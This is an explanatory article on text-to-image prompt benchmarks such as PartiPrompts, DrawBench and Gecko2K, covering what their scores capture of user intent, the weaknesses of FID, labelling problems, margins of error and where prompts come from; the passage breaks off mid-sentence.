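# Prompt benchmarks for text-to-image models and what they measure of human intent

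## From an intention to a benchmark score

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture to match a written description. Developers train these models on very large collections of images paired with text. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many small steps, each steered by an encoded version of the text. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) presented one such model, Imagen. An autoregressive model assembles the picture from a fixed stock of small visual units, one after another, much as a language model assembles a sentence from words. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presented Parti, an autoregressive model with a stock of 8,192 units. Text-to-image models are now in mass use, and OpenAI's *Introducing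 Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's own products generate 4 billion images a week.

Researchers usually compare text-to-image models by running a prompt benchmark. A prompt is the text instruction given to the model. Researchers give every model the same set of prompts, have people or software score the resulting images, and average the scores to rank the models. This procedure doesn't involve the person who wanted an image or consider their intent, meaning what they wanted to see, whether or not the prompt says it. How well a score reflects intent depends on what is lost between the person's wish and the ranking, and something can be lost at every step.

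### From the wish to the ranking

PartiPrompts, the set of about 1,600 prompts that Yu and colleagues published alongside Parti, includes "7 dogs sitting around a poker table, two of which are turning away". They labelled each prompt by its subject (here, animals) and by what makes it hard (here, quantity). Suppose someone types this prompt because they need a picture for an invitation to a card night. They imagine an oil painting in warm lamplight, close in style to the well-known paintings of dogs playing poker, with two dogs turning away in a sulk because they have lost. The prompt leaves out the oil paint, the lamplight, the sulk and the allusion to those paintings.

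This first step, putting the wish into words, can lose more of what a person wanted than a weak model does. *AtelierEval* (2026), a benchmark for the people and language models who write prompts, compared 24 novices with 24 experienced users on tasks with fixed lists of requirements. Novices using Gemini 3 Pro Image, a strong recent model from Google, got pictures that met 58.2% of the requirements. Experienced users got 65.4% with SDXL, an open model from 2023, and 84.9% with Gemini 3 Pro Image. Experienced users therefore scored almost 27 points higher than novices on Gemini, while their own scores were just under 20 points higher on Gemini than on SDXL. These figures probably overstate how much the writer's skill matters in everyday use, because the benchmark selected tasks that models handle badly unless they are worded well, and participants could not look at a result and try again.

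Part of the difficulty is that users do not know how a model will interpret their words, and the system lacks information about what they want. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026) describe this problem and present a tool that has users choose between example pictures before it generates anything. In a study with 128 people, participants rated the match between result and intention 19.8% higher with the tool than with ordinary prompting, so asking users recovered at least some of the intent missing from their prompts.

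The next step is prompt rewriting, in which a language model expands the user's prompt before the image is generated. ChatGPT and Gemini do this without showing the user, according to *AtelierEval*, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a mode that turns "a basic prompt" into a researched, thought-through image. For the card-night picture, the rewriter must choose a medium. If it chooses photography, the person gets a crisp photograph of seven dogs but not the kind of picture they wanted.

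The image a model generates from a prompt depends partly on chance. When Yu and colleagues asked Parti for ten red apples, the eight top-ranked pictures from one batch contained 8, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 11 and 6 apples. A benchmark that checked only one of those pictures would have passed or failed the model by chance. The number of images generated per prompt varies a lot between evaluations. Yu and colleagues generated 16 and had a second model pick the best, *AtelierEval* kept the best of four, and *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) took a single image from each of four systems for each of its 48 prompts. A score for the best of 16 images measures something quite different from what a user sees on the first try.

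A judge now compares the picture with the prompt. Often this is a judge model, an AI model that scores images in place of a person. Most current judge models are vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text. The judge has no information about the card night, so it needs another standard for a good result. The instructions in *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (2025) tell the judge model to begin by forming its "own expectation" of a good output. The 48-prompt benchmark goes further and has a language model write the scoring questions after seeing each picture. That can catch faults nobody would have listed in advance, such as garbled lettering on a sign that the prompt never mentioned. But it also means that four systems given the same prompt face four somewhat different tests.

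Averaging scores hides differences between prompts and between users. In *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues tested 26 models on 12 aspects, one of which was how well the image matched the text, and found no model that excelled at all of them. DALL-E 2 did well on matching the text, and Openjourney did well on aesthetics. Any single ranking has to weigh such strengths against each other, and a user who needs exactly seven dogs would weigh them differently from one who wants a funny oil painting.

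*AtelierEval* condenses the usual arrangement into a formula. A benchmark looks for the model

$$M^* = \arg\max_{M}\ \mathbb{E}_{p\in D}\big[S(M(p),\, I_p)\big]$$

where D is the collection of prompts, M(p) is the picture that model M makes from prompt p, and S is the score. The term I_p stands for the "literal intent": what the prompt states, plus the look it implies. The user's actual goal has its own symbol in the paper, a plain I, and that symbol does not occur in this formula.

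### What the poker prompt settles

Part of the prompt turns easily into a checklist, a set of yes/no questions about the image. Each question covers one atom, meaning one requirement that a judge can check separately:

- Does the picture show exactly seven dogs?
- Is there a poker table?
- Are the dogs sitting around it?
- Are exactly two of the dogs turning away?

This was hard for the models of 2022. Yu and colleagues found that Parti could reliably produce up to seven objects of one kind, as long as the prompt did not mix in other details. The prompt here nests a count of two within a count of seven.

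The last question is also ambiguous, because the two dogs could be turning away from the viewer or from the table. In a picture of a round table seen from one side, the nearest dogs have their backs to the viewer but face the table. A judge will pass that picture under the first reading and fail it under the second. So even the checkable part of a prompt needs some interpretation before anyone can score it.

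The prompt leaves everything else open: the medium (photograph or painting), the breeds, the room, the mood, and whether the picture should refer to the famous paintings. The person does not care about some of these, such as the breeds, but has a firm wish about the medium and did not write it down. The text does not distinguish these cases, so a judge who works from the text alone has to treat the medium as just as free as the breed.

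### Stated content, implied content and satisfaction

A score might measure faithfulness, which is whether the image shows what the prompt states. Many papers also call this prompt following or text-image alignment. The four questions above measure it. Of the possible targets, it is the easiest to define and the best suited to a fixed list of prompts.

A score might also cover content that the prompt implies. Most readers would expect cards on a poker table, probably chips, and five dogs paying attention to the game. Seven dogs around a bare table could pass all four checks and still look wrong. Reasonable judges will disagree, though, about how much a text implies. Style can be implied too, and *AtelierEval* includes among its tasks' intended difficulties a style or medium that the request suggests but doesn't name.

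A score might instead measure whether the person is satisfied, which can differ from whether the image is faithful. The card-night host may reject a flawless photograph, and may be delighted with a painting that has the lamplight, the sulk and only six dogs. *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark of world knowledge in image generation, allows for this by having annotators rate overall satisfaction from 1 to 5, separately from image quality and aesthetics. Under its guidelines, annotators don't compute satisfaction as a fixed mixture of the other ratings. Where a task depends on facts, an error in the core facts can greatly lower the rating of a beautiful image, while in a more open task beauty may make up for a small error.

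Those annotators are still estimating someone else's satisfaction. *PromptSculptor* (2025), which tested a system for improving prompts, measured satisfaction more directly. Twenty volunteers wrote 60 deliberately vague prompts, rated the first images from 0 to 100, and recorded how many times they had to change the prompt before they were satisfied. They were judging the images against their own intent, which is hard to arrange for a fixed set of prompts written by strangers. An outsider can't reliably infer that intent from the finished picture either. *Graphic-Design-Bench* (2026) had models infer the purpose behind 989 design templates from the images alone, and noted that several plausible intents could explain the same design.

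Preference, another quantity, is which of two images a person likes better, for whatever reason. People easily mistake it for satisfaction, but someone can prefer one image and have no use for either. An arena is a public site that collects preferences on a large scale by having users submit prompts, compare images from two anonymous models and vote for one. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), the Chinese news site IT之家's weekly summary of one arena's rankings, cautions that such scores reflect users' subjective preferences and do not test absolute ability.

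### Why prompt sets appeared in 2022

Earlier tests had trouble even with stated content. Most of their prompts were captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs from Flickr. In *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) had crowd workers describe the photographs in order to test software that writes captions for images. The workers had to use at least eight words, describe the important parts of the scene, skip unimportant details and avoid naming people. The captions average 10.5 words, by Yu and colleagues' count, and a typical one is "A bowl of broccoli and apples with a utensil."

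The captions describe existing photographs, which made sense for captioning. They are odd test prompts for an image generator because the people who wrote them did not want a picture. The photographs came from searches for pairs of 80 common object types, so unusual scenes, such as dogs playing cards, were unlikely to turn up.

By 2022 the captions were also too easy. Saharia and colleagues showed raters an image with its caption and asked whether the caption described it accurately, counting "yes" as 100, "somewhat" as 50 and "no" as 0. Imagen's pictures averaged 91.4 and the original photographs 91.9, which left almost no room for a better model to score higher. The team also compared two ways of encoding the prompt. The two performed about equally on MS-COCO, but on harder prompts raters preferred one for both image quality and match with the text.

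The standard automatic score had a more basic problem. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, to judge an older family of image generators by how closely their output resembled real images. To compute it, one runs a set of real images and a set of generated images through Inception, an image-recognition network, and records the network's internal description of each image as a list of numbers. One then summarises each set by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which captures how the numbers vary together, and calculates

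$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

with r for the real set and g for the generated one. Lower is better, and two sets with identical statistics score zero.

This calculation does not use the prompt. If the generated images were shuffled, so that the poker prompt got the broccoli and the broccoli caption got the dogs, the FID would stay the same. Yu and colleagues report that Parti scored 7.23 on MS-COCO and Imagen 7.27, while 30,000 photographs picked at random from the MS-COCO training set, without regard to the captions, scored 2.47. That is better than every model in their comparison, including a version of Parti with extra training on MS-COCO, which scored 3.22.

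*Text-Free Learning of a Natural Language Interface for Pretrained Face Generators* (2022) found that methods that ignored the text could still get a good FID. Following the text can even worsen the score, because a generator that follows 400 particular descriptions of faces will produce a different mix of faces from the broad reference collection, and FID counts that difference as error.

FID also needs real images for comparison, and none exist of what a user imagined. *Human Preference Score* (2023) observes that for users' own prompts the target is the user's intention, which can only be inferred from the text. It used the closest existing image from a large web collection as a substitute. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) later included the prompt in the calculation, three years after researchers had started looking for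 other metrics.

Researchers had an automatic measure of how well an image matches its text, the CLIP score, which uses a neural network to rate the similarity between the two. Saharia and colleagues noted that CLIP is ineffective at counting, so it is a poor way to check whether an image shows the seven dogs a prompt asked for. In response, they created DrawBench, a set of 200 deliberately demanding prompts. Yu and colleagues produced PartiPrompts in the same year. Both sets include scenes that no one has photographed, so there is no reference picture for comparison, and a person has to judge each image against its prompt.

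## PartiPrompts: sorting prompts by category and challenge type

PartiPrompts is the larger of the two prompt sets from 2022, and researchers still use it. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark for prompt following. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) used it to compare ways of training two older open models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The copy on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, has 1,632 prompts, all in English. The paper that introduced the set rounds its size to 1,600.

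Yu and colleagues wrote most of the prompts in PartiPrompts and took about 110 (7%) from papers on earlier image generators such as DALL-E and GLIDE. They designed many prompts to provoke errors they already knew about, and developed some of the long ones by repeatedly revising a prompt in response to Parti's images. The set is therefore weighted towards the weaknesses of a single 2022 model.

### Twelve categories and eleven challenge types

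Every prompt has two labels. The category records what the prompt is about.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Concepts, single words, bare numbers | "infinity" |
| Animals | Animals as the main participants | "A cat dreaming about becoming a tiger" |
| Artifacts | Objects that people have made | "a coffee mug with an ankh symbol on it" |
| Arts | Existing paintings, or new images in the form of one | "a dutch baroque painting of a horse in a field of flowers" |
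| Food & Beverage | Things to eat and drink | "milk pouring from a glass into a bowl" |
| Illustrations | Diagrams, symbols, geometric shapes | "a diagram of brain function" |
| Indoor Scenes | Objects and events indoors | "a small kitchen with a white goat in it" |
| Outdoor Scenes | Objects and events outdoors | "a peaceful lakeside landscape with migrating herd of sauropods" |
| People | Human beings as the main participants | "a tall man stooping down to enter a low red sports car" |
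| Produce & Plants | Plants, fruit, vegetables, seeds | "a pineapple surfing on a wave" |
| Vehicles | Man-made means of transport | "a boat in the canals of venice" |
| World Knowledge | Real places and objects | "view of the Great Wall from its base" |

The challenge type records what should make the prompt hard. Yu and colleagues sort these types into three difficulty groups, Standard, Intermediate and Challenging, each with about a third of the prompts. The Challenging group contains seven types.

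| Challenge type | What the prompt asks for | Example | Difficulty group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | One subject, little or no detail | "a rabbit" | Standard |
| Simple Detail | A few high-level details | "a pumpkin with a candle in it" | Standard |
| Fine-grained Detail | Specific attributes or actions | "a bamboo ladder propped up against an oak tree" | Intermediate |
| Style & Format | A particular look or medium | "a horse in a field in Minecraft style" | Intermediate |
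| Complex | Many interacting details or participants | a 67-word description of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* | Challenging |
| Imagination | Things unlikely to exist today | "a toaster shaking hands with a microwave" | Challenging |
| Linguistic Structures | Difficult words or syntax | "The horse raced past the barn fell" | Challenging |
| Perspective | A viewpoint | "the back of a violin" | Challenging |
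| Properties & Positioning | The right attributes and places for several objects | "a large yellow sphere behind a small purple pyramid" | Challenging |
| Quantity | A number of things | "Four cats surrounding a dog" | Challenging |
| Writing & Symbols | Legible words or signs | "a t-shirt with 'ANKH' written on it" | Challenging |

Two of the Linguistic Structures prompts differ only in their last word, which tells the reader what "it" refers to. In both, a dog chases a cat, the cat runs up a tree, and "it" waits, either at the top (the cat) or at the bottom (the dog). Other prompts of this type test negation, such as "a marina without any boats in it", and a few are ambiguous.

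The difficulty groups depend only on the labels, so a prompt's group can seem mismatched to its difficulty. "A pig face" counts as Challenging because it has the Perspective label, while "derision" counts as Standard because it has the Basic label. The prompts "42" and "300" are also labeled Basic, though the dataset on Hugging Face includes the note "Simple numbers but challenging" for both. A model's average on the Standard group therefore includes its results on some hard prompts.

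### Most of the prompts are short

The *Starry Night* description that opens the first figure of the Parti paper is unusually long for a PartiPrompts entry. It is about as long as the longest prompt in the dataset, which has 389 characters. The shortest prompt is "0". Of the first hundred prompts in the file, all of them Basic, 41 are a single word and 92 have three words or fewer.

*ELLA* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of much longer prompts, puts the average for earlier sets such as PartiPrompts at about 10 to 20 tokens, the word fragments that a text encoder reads. That is roughly 8 to 15 words by the rule of thumb in *OneIG-Bench* (2025), which equates four tokens with three words. MS-COCO captions average 10.5 words, so if PartiPrompts is harder than those captions, the reason is what its prompts ask for, since they are not much longer. *OneIG-Bench* counts prompts under 30 words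 as short and those over 60 as long. By that standard, the *Starry Night* prompt is one of very few long prompts in PartiPrompts, if not the only one.

Very short prompts are hard to score. *TIFA* (2023), a method that rates faithfulness by asking questions about the image, left out the Abstract category and every prompt of fewer than three words, leaving 1,420 prompts, about 210 fewer than the full set. A prompt like "hope" names nothing specific to ask about. People can still judge which of two pictures suits the word better, but they will rely on their own idea of hope, which may differ from that of the person who wrote the prompt.

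### One category and one challenge for each prompt

Most prompts could take several labels. To keep the analysis simple, Yu and colleagues assigned each prompt one category and one challenge type by hand, using a few priority rules to settle conflicts. People always comes first, so a team playing baseball at the beach goes under People, not Outdoor Scenes. They chose this rule so that researchers studying bias could include or exclude all the prompts about people in one step. A proper noun usually puts a prompt in World Knowledge, even if it asks for a painting of a Paris street. Yu and colleagues also favoured categories with few examples, so a raccoon in a top hat, in the style of Van Gogh, goes under Arts because Animals already has plenty.

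The labels don't always follow the rules. The raccoon prompt, for instance, contains a proper noun. "Salvador Dalí" is in People, although that category's definition excludes specific individuals. And a prompt about the Great Pyramids on the moon, with an astronaut's back in the foreground, is in World Knowledge on Hugging Face, so removing the People category doesn't remove every prompt that includes a person.

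A bigger problem is that many prompts are hard in several ways at once. One describes a smiling sloth wearing a kilt, a bowtie, a cowboy hat and a leather jacket. The sloth holds a large book and a quarterstaff and stands on a lawn just in front of a gleaming, flower-painted VW van, in a wide-angle shot from a low viewpoint. The prompt contains about fifteen atoms and is labeled World Knowledge and Perspective. If a model gets the camera angle right but omits the kilt, raters may mark the image down, and the loss will count against the model's handling of perspective. A nearly identical prompt ends with "ink sketch" instead of the lens instruction. It is labeled Style & Format, which moves it from the Challenging group to the Intermediate one.

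The same thing happens with simpler prompts. A stack of three red cubes with a blue sphere on one side and two green cones on the other requires correct counting but is labelled Properties & Positioning, so it doesn't affect the Quantity score, which covers only the prompts labelled Quantity. "A wooden post in front of a patch of tall grass" contains no writing but is labelled Writing & Symbols, probably because the prompts near it in the file describe posts with numbers painted on them. A checklist avoids much of this problem because it scores each atom separately.

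### DrawBench: one list of labels for everything

Saharia and colleagues gave the 200 prompts of DrawBench one label each, from a single list of 11. Eight of the labels name an ability:

- Colors, Counting, Positional and Text are what they sound like.
- Conflicting covers improbable interactions, such as "A panda making latte art."
- Description covers long or complex descriptions of objects, some of which never name the object. "A mechanical or electrical device for measuring time" is a clock.
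- Rare Words and Misspellings include "Octothorpe" and "Tcennis rpacket."

The other three labels, DALL-E, Marcus et al. and Reddit, only record where the prompts came from (Gary Marcus, a critic of DALL-E 2, had published a set of difficult prompts). "A triangular purple flower pot" is in the DALL-E group and a yellow and black bus in a rainforest is in the Reddit group, so neither counts towards Colors, even though both depend on colour. PartiPrompts labels subject and challenge type separately, so its users can at least check whether a model is worse at counting animals than at counting vehicles.

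DrawBench's comparison procedure is more demanding in one respect, because it uses randomly drawn images, which show how a model usually behaves, unlike Parti's best-of-16 pictures. Raters saw eight images from each of two models and said which set had higher quality and which better represented the text, or that they were indifferent. Twenty-five people rated each label, 275 in all.

Raters clearly preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 on text match for 7 of the 11 labels and on image quality for all 11. They preferred Imagen to GLIDE, an earlier diffusion model, on text match for 8 labels and on image quality for 10. Colors, Positional and Text were among the labels where Imagen led DALL-E 2 by the most. Imagen and DALL-E 2 both did poorly on Conflicting prompts such as "A horse riding an astronaut". These results call for some caution because the team that built Imagen also chose the prompts.

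### The side-by-side study on PartiPrompts

Yu and colleagues used PartiPrompts to compare the full Parti model, which has 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), with a 3-billion-parameter version and with a retrieval baseline. Instead of generating an image, the baseline searches about 4 billion training images and returns the one that best matches the prompt. Yu and colleagues did not compare Parti with Imagen or DALL-E 2 on PartiPrompts.

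Annotators saw two images for the same prompt in random order, without the models' names. They chose the one with higher quality, which mostly meant realism, and the one that matched the prompt better. Five annotators judged each pair, and the image with at least three votes won.

| The 20-billion model against | Prompts | Preferred on realism | Preferred on text match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 3-billion model | PartiPrompts | 56.8% | 62.7% |
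| Retrieval | PartiPrompts | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Retrieval | MS-COCO captions | 45.2% | 55.2% |

The comparison with image retrieval is a good argument for the new prompts. For an MS-COCO caption, a search through billions of images nearly always finds a suitable one, and because the result is a real image, retrieval beat Parti on realism. For many PartiPrompts, no suitable image exists. Parti's lead on text match grew from about 10 points on MS-COCO to over 50 on PartiPrompts. Parti also won on realism there, even though the retrieved images were real, perhaps because annotators were reluctant to favour a picture that had little to do with the prompt.

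Increasing Parti's size improved text match more than realism. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because realism depends largely on the component that turns Parti's visual units into pixels, which both versions shared. On text match, the larger model gained most in Abstract, World Knowledge, Vehicles and Arts, while the two performed about equally on Produce & Plants. By challenge type, the biggest gains were in Writing & Symbols, Perspective and Imagination. Only the 20-billion-parameter model drew a correct blue Porsche 356. The smaller one drew a clean-looking car that never existed, apparently a blend of several 1960s sports cars.

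Abstract is among the categories where the larger model improved most on the smaller one, but it is also the only category where Parti did not beat image retrieval on text match.

Category and challenge labels also interact. On realism, annotators preferred the larger model for every challenge type except Basic, and especially clearly in the Abstract category. But nearly all Abstract prompts are also Basic. Yu and colleagues count only 46 Abstract prompts, and 45 of the first hundred prompts in the file have both labels. So although separate charts for categories and challenge types don't show it, the larger model must have done worse than the smaller one on the other Basic prompts, such as those for rabbits and teapots.

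All of these percentages are relative, so if both models draw six dogs instead of seven, one of them still wins the comparison. The 62.7% therefore doesn't measure how often the larger model's image was right. A later public vote on Hugging Face's *SDXL* dataset page came closer to measuring that. The page lists 219 images that SDXL made from PartiPrompts and that voters marked "Not solved", meaning that the image did not match the prompt well enough.

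### How much a small group of prompts can show

Twelve categories and eleven challenge types make 132 possible pairs, so an even spread of the 1,600 prompts would put about 12 in each. The actual spread is far from even, since nearly all prompts in the Abstract category have the challenge type Basic.

For a preference share p measured on n independent prompts, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

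and it is largest when p is 50%. That gives:

| Group of prompts | n | Margin at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All of PartiPrompts | 1,600 | 2.5 points |
| A category of average size | 133 | 8.5 points |
| Abstract | 46 | 14 points |
| A DrawBench label of average size | 18 | 23 points |
| A category and challenge pair of average size | 12 | 28 points |

The overall result of 62.7% is reliable, with an interval from about 60% to 65%. The same share on the 46 Abstract prompts would have an interval from 49% to 77%, which includes an even split. Claiming that a model gained more in Abstract than in another category requires comparing two shares, and the margin of error on their difference is even larger, about 17 points if the other category is of average size. With 23 labels, about one should appear significant by chance even if the two models are equally good.

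Adding raters doesn't solve this. It reduces the noise in the verdict on each prompt, but ratings from 25 people on the same 18 prompts don't show how a model would do on a different prompt.

Near-duplicates make matters worse. PartiPrompts contains families of prompts that differ in one or two words. On Hugging Face there are twelve of the form "Downtown X at sunrise", nine portraits of the same gecko in different media, and nine Athenian vases on which pandas, pangolins or toucans play various sports. These are useful for controlled comparisons, because only one thing changes at a time. As a sample they are worth less than their number. If prompts come in families of m, and outcomes within a family have correlation ρ, then n prompts carry as much information as

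$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, which is only an illustration, the nine vases count as 1.8 prompts. *Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction* (2024) dealt with the problem by keeping one random prompt from each group of similar ones, such as the giant cobras made from corn, sushi, pancake and salad. That left 1,338 prompts. For the set as a whole the loss hardly matters, as the margin rises only from 2.5 to 2.7 points. It matters much more within World Knowledge, which contains both the city skylines and the vases.

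Recent papers vary in how carefully they handle small groups of prompts. *SDXL* (2023) compared its model with Midjourney 5.1 and reported a lead in four of six categories, and a lead or no significant difference in seven of ten challenge types. Stating significance is good practice, but in a small group "no significant difference" may only mean that there were too few prompts to detect one. The comparison by category also used SDXL without its refinement stage, while the comparison by challenge type included it, so the two breakdowns describe somewhat different systems.

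*PG-MAP* (2026) merged the challenge types into five groups and tested four variants of a method for steering SDXL. It reports a "clean prompt-type split" in which different variants suit different prompts. By PickScore, a model trained to predict which image people prefer, the variants beat the unmodified SDXL on 54% to 59% of the 61 prompts in the smallest group, Linguistic, and on 50% to 56% of the 125 Binding prompts. The margins of error are about 12.5 and 9 points, so none of these eight results is distinguishable from chance. The gains on the largest group, with 923 prompts, are better supported. Two variants won on about 57% of those prompts, with a margin of error of 3 points.

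Using a subset of PartiPrompts can change how much each category counts toward the average score. *FestDPO* (2026) drew 500 prompts, with an equal number from each category. Abstract prompts make up about 3% of PartiPrompts but a twelfth of such a sample, so they count roughly three times as much as usual. Equal weighting may be sensible, but scores on this subset aren't comparable with scores on the full set.

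*Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (2026) is a good example of how to calculate the margin of error. It collected three judgments per image pair on 200 PartiPrompts. Treating the 600 judgments as independent would give a margin of 4 points. But three people looking at the same pair tend to agree, and if they always agreed, the true margin would be 7. The researchers resampled whole prompts 10,000 times, keeping each prompt's judgments together, so the interval reflects how much the raters actually agreed. This still assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the prompts one cares about, when in fact a few researchers made them up, and no margin of error accounts for that.

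### The failures of 2022 and what remains of them

Yu and colleagues list 19 kinds of difficulty, and the prompt "two baseballs to the left of three tennis balls" illustrates several of them. Parti got the counts and the arrangement wrong in all four images of a batch. In some of them the baseballs turned yellow. The paper calls this colour bleeding, where one object's colour spreads to another whose colour the prompt doesn't specify. Some baseballs also had tennis-ball fuzz, because similar objects tend to merge. The Great Pyramid and Mount Everest merged in the same way, into a snowy hybrid.

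Parti often placed objects correctly above or below each other, but left and right were usually random. It mostly failed at negation. When asked for a plate without bananas next to a glass without orange juice, it drew both bananas and juice. It did produce a few images with no bananas, but the second model, which picks the best of the batch, ranked them very low. Selection made the negation errors worse, but it seemed to help with counting. When the prompt asked for five red apples, the top six images all had five.

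Strong patterns in the training data caused other errors. Parti had trouble drawing a horse on top of an astronaut, and the authors succeeded only by dropping the word "riding" and asking for a horse sitting on the astronaut's shoulders. Even then, most of the images had errors.

The catalogue doesn't give failure rates. The authors deliberately picked bad images, often from low in the ranking, and many of the same batches contained good ones. They also point out that the faults aren't inherent in the task. WordsEye, a rule-based program from 2001, built simple 3D scenes from text and handled counts, negation, relative size and position precisely, though its range and visual quality were far below Parti's.

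Counting is the clearest example of a challenge that models still struggle with. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 failure modes in five models from the Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 families, and reported that such models still often get the number of objects or their colours wrong. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) tested a newer open model on GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts about objects. The model scored 1.00 for drawing a single object, 0.98 for drawing two objects together, 0.84 for giving each object its own attributes (failures here produce colour bleeding), and only 0.53 for counting.

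Models have probably become much better at placing objects correctly. *LLaDA-Image* reports an overall GenEval score of 0.85 across six skills, and if that is a plain average, the score for spatial position can't be much below 0.7. Parti, by comparison, mixed up left and right at random, so this is a large improvement, at least on short prompts with few objects. GenEval doesn't test negation, so a high score doesn't show that a model can leave out objects the prompt excludes, such as the bananas.

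Older models that researchers still train and test also tend toward familiar scenes. In *Seeing Through Preferences*, a Stable Diffusion model trained on one set of preference data was given the prompt "a dog riding a bicycle" and generated a person on the bicycle, holding the dog. The same base model, trained on a different selection of preferences, put the dog on the bicycle.

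## Where benchmark prompts come from

A few researchers wrote most of PartiPrompts, largely to expose faults in their own model. Later benchmarks took their prompts from pooled existing datasets, language models writing to a plan, professional designers, or what people had typed into a public site. Because a benchmark score is an average over prompts, the source of the prompts determines whose requests the score reflects.

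### Pooling existing datasets

Lee and colleagues assembled 62 scenarios for HEIM, their evaluation of 26 models. Each scenario is a group of prompts for one kind of use. They drew on existing datasets such as MS-COCO, which is an easy way to get variety. But reused prompts still reflect their original purpose, which for MS-COCO captions was to describe photographs.

*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds half of its 2,000-prompt benchmark, Gecko2K, from ten datasets already pooled in an earlier benchmark. Only two of the ten, DiffusionDB and a set of Midjourney prompts, consist of text that people typed into a public image generator. The others include descriptions of photographs and body poses, and the TIFA prompts, many of which come from PartiPrompts.

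The earlier benchmark was a random sample of prompts capped at 200 characters, which left some skills with few prompts. Wiles and colleagues had a language model tag the words in every prompt by type, such as entity, count or style. They then drew 1,000 prompts, giving extra weight to rare skills such as text and shapes, and dropped the cap. The new set has 175 prompts longer than 200 characters, the longest at 570. Its coverage is still uneven because resampling can't add kinds of prompts that the sources lack. For example, few of the lettering prompts involve numerals or long strings.

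### Writing prompts to a plan

For the other half of Gecko2K, Wiles and colleagues started from the skills and worked towards the prompts. Text rendering shows the procedure:

1. Choose a skill. They settled on twelve, including counting, colour, spatial relations and text rendering.
2. Split it into sub-skills. Text rendering became numbers and symbols, length, gibberish, and typography. The whole set has 36 sub-skills.
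3. Generate prompts. They showed a language model a few finished examples, each headed by the properties it should have. One specifies an English text of 20 characters, "look at that shadow!", followed by a caption that puts those words on a picture of a stone's shadow from an ant's point of view. The model then wrote a new text and caption for a different length or language.
4. Check by hand. The researchers confirmed that each prompt was reasonable and fluent, and that it had the properties they had asked for.

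A language model can produce any number of prompts, so the researchers could decide how many to write for each sub-skill. They used other sources for some sub-skills. For instance, crowd workers wrote 38 long prompts, and the researchers took the names of artworks and products from Wikidata, ranked by how prominent their Wikipedia pages were.

The plan also controls difficulty. Counting prompts start with "2 cats", move to "5 burgers and one bonsai", and end with comparisons such as "There are more shirts than pizzas." If a model gets the cats right and the burgers wrong, a researcher knows roughly where its counting starts to fail. But hardly anyone needs a picture of "A plastic couch, a cyan blueberry, and 2 plates." These prompts reflect a theory of what is hard for image generators, drawn partly from known failures and partly from psychology experiments, such as the test in which the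 word "yellow" appears in blue letters.

SDXL and Google's Muse compare differently on the two halves of Gecko2K. When annotators judged the images word by word against the prompt, SDXL averaged 0.87 and Muse 0.84 on the pooled half, while Muse averaged 0.88 and SDXL 0.80 on the synthetic half. The two models were similar on the pooled half in a significance test, so a team using only those prompts would have no reason to prefer Muse.

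### Asking professional designers

*GenAI-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,600 prompts from professional designers who use Midjourney and Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Annotators checked more than 5,000 skill tags, about three per prompt. A prompt that involves both counting and comparison therefore counts towards both skills. PartiPrompts can't record this kind of overlap because it gives each prompt a single challenge type.

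According to the dataset's description, its prompts are "free of subjective or inappropriate content". Leaving out subjective content makes it easier for raters to agree on whether an image matches its prompt, but it means that the prompts, which come from designers, cover only the part of a design request that an outsider can check. Designers' clients also ask for qualities like elegance or warmth, and a designer who can't get these from a model will not use it.

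### Taking prompts from an arena

An arena supplies prompts from people who wanted to see the result. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, built their benchmark from one as follows:

1. Collect the prompts that users submitted from January to March 2026.
2. Filter them. The researchers removed unsafe content, personal information, exact duplicates, prompts in languages other than English, and entries that were not requests for a new image, such as scraps of chat or edits that need an uploaded picture.
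3. Have Gemini 3 Pro turn each prompt into a checklist.
4. Read through the pool and pick 310 prompts with very long texts and many questions.

Ban and colleagues describe the 310 prompts as roughly balanced over six visual styles: 3D modelling, art, cartoon, photorealism, portraits and commercial design. They did not select for this balance, and the counts range from 59 for 3D modelling to 30 for commercial design. Another 21 prompts, mainly about lettering, form a seventh group. The labels overlap, and 93% of the prompts have at least two of the seven.

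The prompts look very different from "2 cats". Some are briefs that a client might send to a graphic designer. One is for a LinkedIn banner with the headline "CAN I TRUST YOUR FORECASTS?", a smaller line about project management and a row of icons. Another is for a technical drawing of an 18-karat gold ring. A third is structured data with labelled fields. It specifies a Hasselblad camera, a 45 mm lens, an aperture of f/11 and an emotional tone of "Tense, elegant, absurdly poised", and it includes a safety check already filled in with "Pass". A language model probably wrote that one, in which case the record doesn't include the user's own words.

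Real prompts also contain things that a checklist handles badly:

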